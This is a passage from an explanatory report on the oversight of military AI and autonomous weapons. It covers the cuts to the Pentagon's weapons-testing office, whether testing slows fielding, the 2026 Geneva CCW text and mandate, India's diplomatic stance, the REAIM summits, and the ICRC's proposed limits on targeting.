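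Operators who expect punishment will also not report near misses, such as almost attacking an ambulance. Civil aviation addresses this by protecting pilots who report many kinds of honest mistake, and a military programme would probably need similar protections.

### A smaller American test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently assesses whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. It reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but the Pentagon can still field a weapon after a bad report. In t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, calls the office the last hurdle before a technology goes into use. Small experiments can go ahead without its assessment.

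In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126, so the two counts probably cover different posts.

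The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the 92 programmes dropped had finished testing or been cancelled, so they no longer needed the check. But by GAO's staffing figures, the number of programmes per position rose from about three to nearly four. Staff told the auditors they were covering weapons outside their background and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The office also closed its division for emerging technologies, although it added units for cyber and space.

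The gap is widest in fast-track programmes, and the drone software could easily become one. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main fast-track route. Its staff warned that the armed services could use these routes to avoid tests the law requires. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm any case of this.

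The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against opponents who adapt. Testing this means having a team repeatedly try to fool the drone software, improving its tricks each time, which takes far more work than scoring the software on a fixed set of pictures. If Congress assigns this duty without funding it, the office will have to test fewer weapons or test each one less thoroughly.

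Outsiders can also see less of its work. By August 2026 the office had put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but it is a better reason to remove sensitive details than to hide whole reports that anyone had been able to copy for years.

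The testing office cannot veto a weapon, so it also relied on publicity for much of its influence. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the press picks up the office's annual report and Congress pays attention to it.

### Do checks slow weapons down?

Hegseth defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers may die waiting for a useful weapon while it undergoes a test that finds no fault. Ukraine's experience partly supports him. It has used AI to let some jammed drones complete part of an attack alone, and either side can lose a technical advantage within months. By the end of a year-long trial, the enemy would often have learned to defeat the software. But Ukraine has published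 too little about errors to show what harm its speed has caused.

Supporters of testing can point to the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun with computer-aided targeting. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, cancelled it in 1985 after tests showed that it would add little to existing defences. The tests kept the Army from depending on a weak weapon, but the programme had already cost about $1.8 billion, and earlier tests would have saved more money.

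There is also evidence that testing can speed up development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policies with the practices of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. GAO made 13 recommendations and concluded that wider use of these practices could speed up weapons purchases. The companies do not face an enemy trying to make their products fail, so the comparison is better evidence for early and frequent testing than for any particular timetable. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that JSP 936 has let teams proceed more confidently, but gives no figures for time saved.

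The delay depends largely on when the checks happen. If the army first tests drone software after delivery and finds a problem with ambulances, the supplier has to collect pictures, retrain the software and start again. If the requirement mentions ambulances, the supplier can find the problem in the first month. After that, the army could run an automatic test overnight on every update and save field trials for larger changes. Some evidence will still take time to gather. An army with no pictures of ambulances in snow has to wait for winter, borrow pictures from an ally or tell its crews not to rely on the software in snow.

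## What have states agreed on autonomous weapons?

Each country decides for itself how to test a weapon and who must approve it. Since 2014 governments have also met in Geneva to discuss common rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that describes these weapons and how people should control them. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an international instrument. They have not agreed to ban any type of autonomous weapon or decided whether the instrument will be binding.

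### How the talks work

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Its specific rules are in separate protocols, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by formally objecting. A government can even stop others from adopting a protocol that it would have been free not to join. Supporters of consensus think that rules on autonomous weapons will have little effect without the countries that build the weapons. South Korea argued in September that all major states must take part for the work to be practical and effective.

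The parties gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, in which officials represent their states. India chaired its first session in 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired this work. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, as he told a preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

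### The text of September 2026

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official adoption date is Friday 4 September, but the chair stopped the clock that evening and the delegates finished overnight.

The group first had to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, defines it as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the last day, according to a UN transcript, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding that, under the final wording, the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. An air defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its crew normally approves each shot.

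He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does. The description excludes a weapon that attacks only a group an officer has picked out, but covers one that chooses its own targets within a category. The similarity to the directive may help explain why the American delegation later praised the wording as flexible and clear.

Swiss delegates described the text as having two tiers, with a ban on some weapons and rules for the rest. The ban is narrow. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses the July draft, which prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. That paragraph was still in the text on the last day. It would plausibly ban a drone that hunts for vehicles across a whole province for a week,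 because nobody could know in advance what the drone would encounter.

For other autonomous weapons, the text calls for control and human judgment, steps to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life, and human responsibility for its use. People must also be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Italy says people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control, and that a weapon may act alone within limits a person has already authorised. On that reading, the jammed drone in the valley would be allowed, since an operator chose the area, the hours and the type of target.

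The need for consensus also shortened the text. One paragraph, partly about manufacturing, used "shall". In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explains that some delegations refused the word because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He therefore deleted the paragraph. More cuts followed in the final hours. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States sought flexibility on human judgment, among other things, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

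| Subject | What the group agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons | Prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law | A ban on weapons that target people |
| Permitted targets | Existing humanitarian law applies | A limit to objects that are military by nature |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, direct or indirect | Limits on a weapon changing its own mission settings |
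| Testing and review | Measures to reduce risk | Technical standards for tests, and legal reviews after modification |
| Responsibility | Measures on human accountability | How to apply them in practice |

Most of the missing items came up in the talks, and France listed several of them as work for the next mandate. Earlier drafts included the limit on targets, but it was gone by July. France wants to stop a weapon from changing its own mission settings, which is especially relevant to AI. If a drone could extend its search from one valley to the next, the operator's judgment about the first valley would not protect people in the second.

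### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties review the whole convention every five years, and the seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle blamed earlier failures on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

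On the first day of the conference, Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, spoke only at the end of the week. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the conference president had to adjourn the session. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of later objections, and the conference never reviewed how well states were following the convention's existing rules.

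Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep people responsible for the use of force. About 100 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Reuters figures that Al Bayan cites. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States instead suggested non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write.

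States reached the compromise, which Peru helped to broker, shortly after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The compromise replaced it with "elaborate", according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

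A mandate that uses the new verb can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. But unlike the Geneva mandate, which leaves the goal open, that mandate named a convention as its goal. The Associated Press described the Geneva mandate as an agreement to extend discussions, while ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) described it as the opening of formal negotiations without a promise of a binding result.

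If states agree on the wording before deciding whether it will be legally binding, a government may accept firmer limits because it can still hope they will be voluntary. It may also resist any firm wording in case the text later becomes law. Either way, opponents can veto the wording and, later, the legal form.

### India's votes and its ambitions

India's defence ministry asked its 2018 task force how to make the country a significant AI power in six kinds of warfare. Indian diplomats have since tried to avoid rules that could hinder that goal. In November 2023, India was one of five states that voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to the UN's record of the committee vote.

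Two years later, India voted for a similar resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and said the CCW was still the right place for the subject.

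That vote had few consequences for India, because the resolution is not binding and any CCW protocol would still need India's consent. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, so India did not vote against it.

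India has been more cautious in Geneva. At the September preparatory meeting, its ambassador called the expert group's text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" but asked for more time for "deliberations" and did not call for negotiations. He wanted states to compare how they apply the text at home, and he warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, that month named India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

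India also wants to limit which law applies. In 2025 it voted for a separate resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs, explaining that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India, 2025). Human rights law is generally stricter than humanitarian law because it allows force only as a last resort.

These positions fit the 2018 aim quite well. India can support human accountability without giving up any weapons, and its three services listed lethal autonomous weapons as a core capability in March 2026. It has reasons for caution, because China and Pakistan are developing military AI and India would not want to accept limits that they avoid. NDTV's *Decisions On Use of Force "Cannot Be Transferred to Machines"* reports that India's ambassador also asked for rules that give developing countries fair access to AI.

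*Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that India should lead the search for common rules because it chaired the first expert group. The article recalls the export controls that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. India had no part in writing those controls, which is a good argument for helping to write the new rules. But India can do that without supporting a binding treaty, since it will be at the talks in 2027 and 2028 anyway.

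### The summits on responsible military AI

The CCW covers only weapons, so it has no role in AI for logistics, intelligence or most decision support. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), for these wider uses. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" on principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunction. The summits' documents are voluntary, and states can decline to endorse them.

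Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the earlier Seoul document. No single country can block a summit declaration, as it can a decision in the CCW, but the summits have not kept the support of the largest military powers.

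Before A Coruña, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina, who attended all five, found that governments everywhere wanted to comply with international law, manage risks, buy AI responsibly and train more experts. Their priorities differed by region. African states worried most about armed groups getting hold of AI. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Many in Latin America, where armed forces do a lot of disaster relief and construction, wanted the talks to concentrate on risks.

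Some Latin American governments also objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI. The disagreement matters because governments can all endorse "responsible use" and then buy very different things, depending on whether they want AI to make their armies more effective or to make war less deadly.

Afina does not count how many states held each of these views, so her findings show the range of opinion better than how common each view was. Participants also wanted the summits to offer practical tools instead of more principles, and many preferred that governments negotiate at the UN. REAIM may therefore be most useful for work such as model contract terms and test methods, which willing states can adopt without waiting for others.

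### Is existing law enough?

Both sides in Geneva agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Opponents of a treaty say humanitarian law already bans indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology is used. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new limits, that autonomous weapons could serve humanitarian law, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. New rules could also go out of date quickly or block useful defences.

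Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing rules are too general. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports in den Bosch's summary of their view, which is that humanitarian law places duties on states and people but not on machines, and that this may leave gaps in accountability. Austria fears that states will interpret the rules differently. For example, one army might test its targeting software on 3,000 pictures of ambulances and another on 30, and both could sincerely claim to respect the rule of distinction. A treaty could set a common minimum standard.

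The ICRC wants two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or programmed to recognise them, because the ICRC thinks such weapons would risk attacking civilians, surrendering soldiers or the wounded in almost any realistic battle. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get these weapons. The second rule would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

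The ICRC illustrates the second rule with a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers. Under existing law, an army could send an autonomous drone after such buses if it believed the software would notice the change. The ICRC's rule would forbid this, however good the software was. The main advantage of a specific rule is that officials can apply it when they buy the weapon, long before a lawyer has to judge a strike.

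The same rule would also forbid some attacks that most people would accept, such as one on ammunition lorries along a front that civilians left months ago. Nor would it prevent every bad strike. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, describes a munition that searches for enemy radars and could hit one standing on infrastructure that civilians also use. The rule would allow this munition because radars are military by nature. The ICRC therefore also wants limits on where and for how long such weapons operate. Gisel is much less worried about warship defences against missiles and does not want to ban every automated weapon.

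Verification is a harder problem for supporters. An update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not, and an inspector would see no difference. But the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. States agreed to it before armies depended on such weapons, which is a reason to act early on autonomous weapons too, though the extent of their use so far is disputed. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have already seen limited use, while experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

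Existing law is enough to condemn the worst weapons, but it gives commanders little guidance on weapons whose legality is unclear. A treaty would help only if it contained limits like those the ICRC proposes. Türkiye maintains that every "must" in the September text only restates duties that each state already has. If the final instrument does no more than that, making it binding will add little. Voluntary guidelines with a clear rule against targeting people might protect more civilians than a binding protocol without one.

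### Going around the veto

If the talks fail in 2028, supporters could try using Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 of the 128 parties and counts 66 that were ready by August 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.

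That is a margin of one, and some of the 66 states might not want to provoke the United States or Russia with an unusual procedure. The support of about 100 states in November suggests that more could join. However, Article 8 also requires a new protocol to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and negotiators adopted the convention by consensus. Opponents could attend the conference and claim their veto again.

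The other way is a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Most of the world's states joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might attempt a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons. India, South Africa and South Korea have spoken against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate within the CCW.

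A treaty without the main developers would still bind its members and could make some companies and banks reluctant to support these weapons. It could include the ban on targeting people that the need for consensus has kept out. But its members would give up a capability that their opponents keep, and several European states have recently left the mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. The pressure could be greater with autonomous weapons, since a country facing large numbers of jam-resistant drones will want its own.

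Supporters would probably do best to use the two years they have, since the September text gives them a base and the United States and Russia have agreed to take part. In the meantime, they could collect signatures for a treaty outside these talks. In 2028, a government that wants to block a binding protocol would then have to consider whether it prefers a treaty that others write without it.
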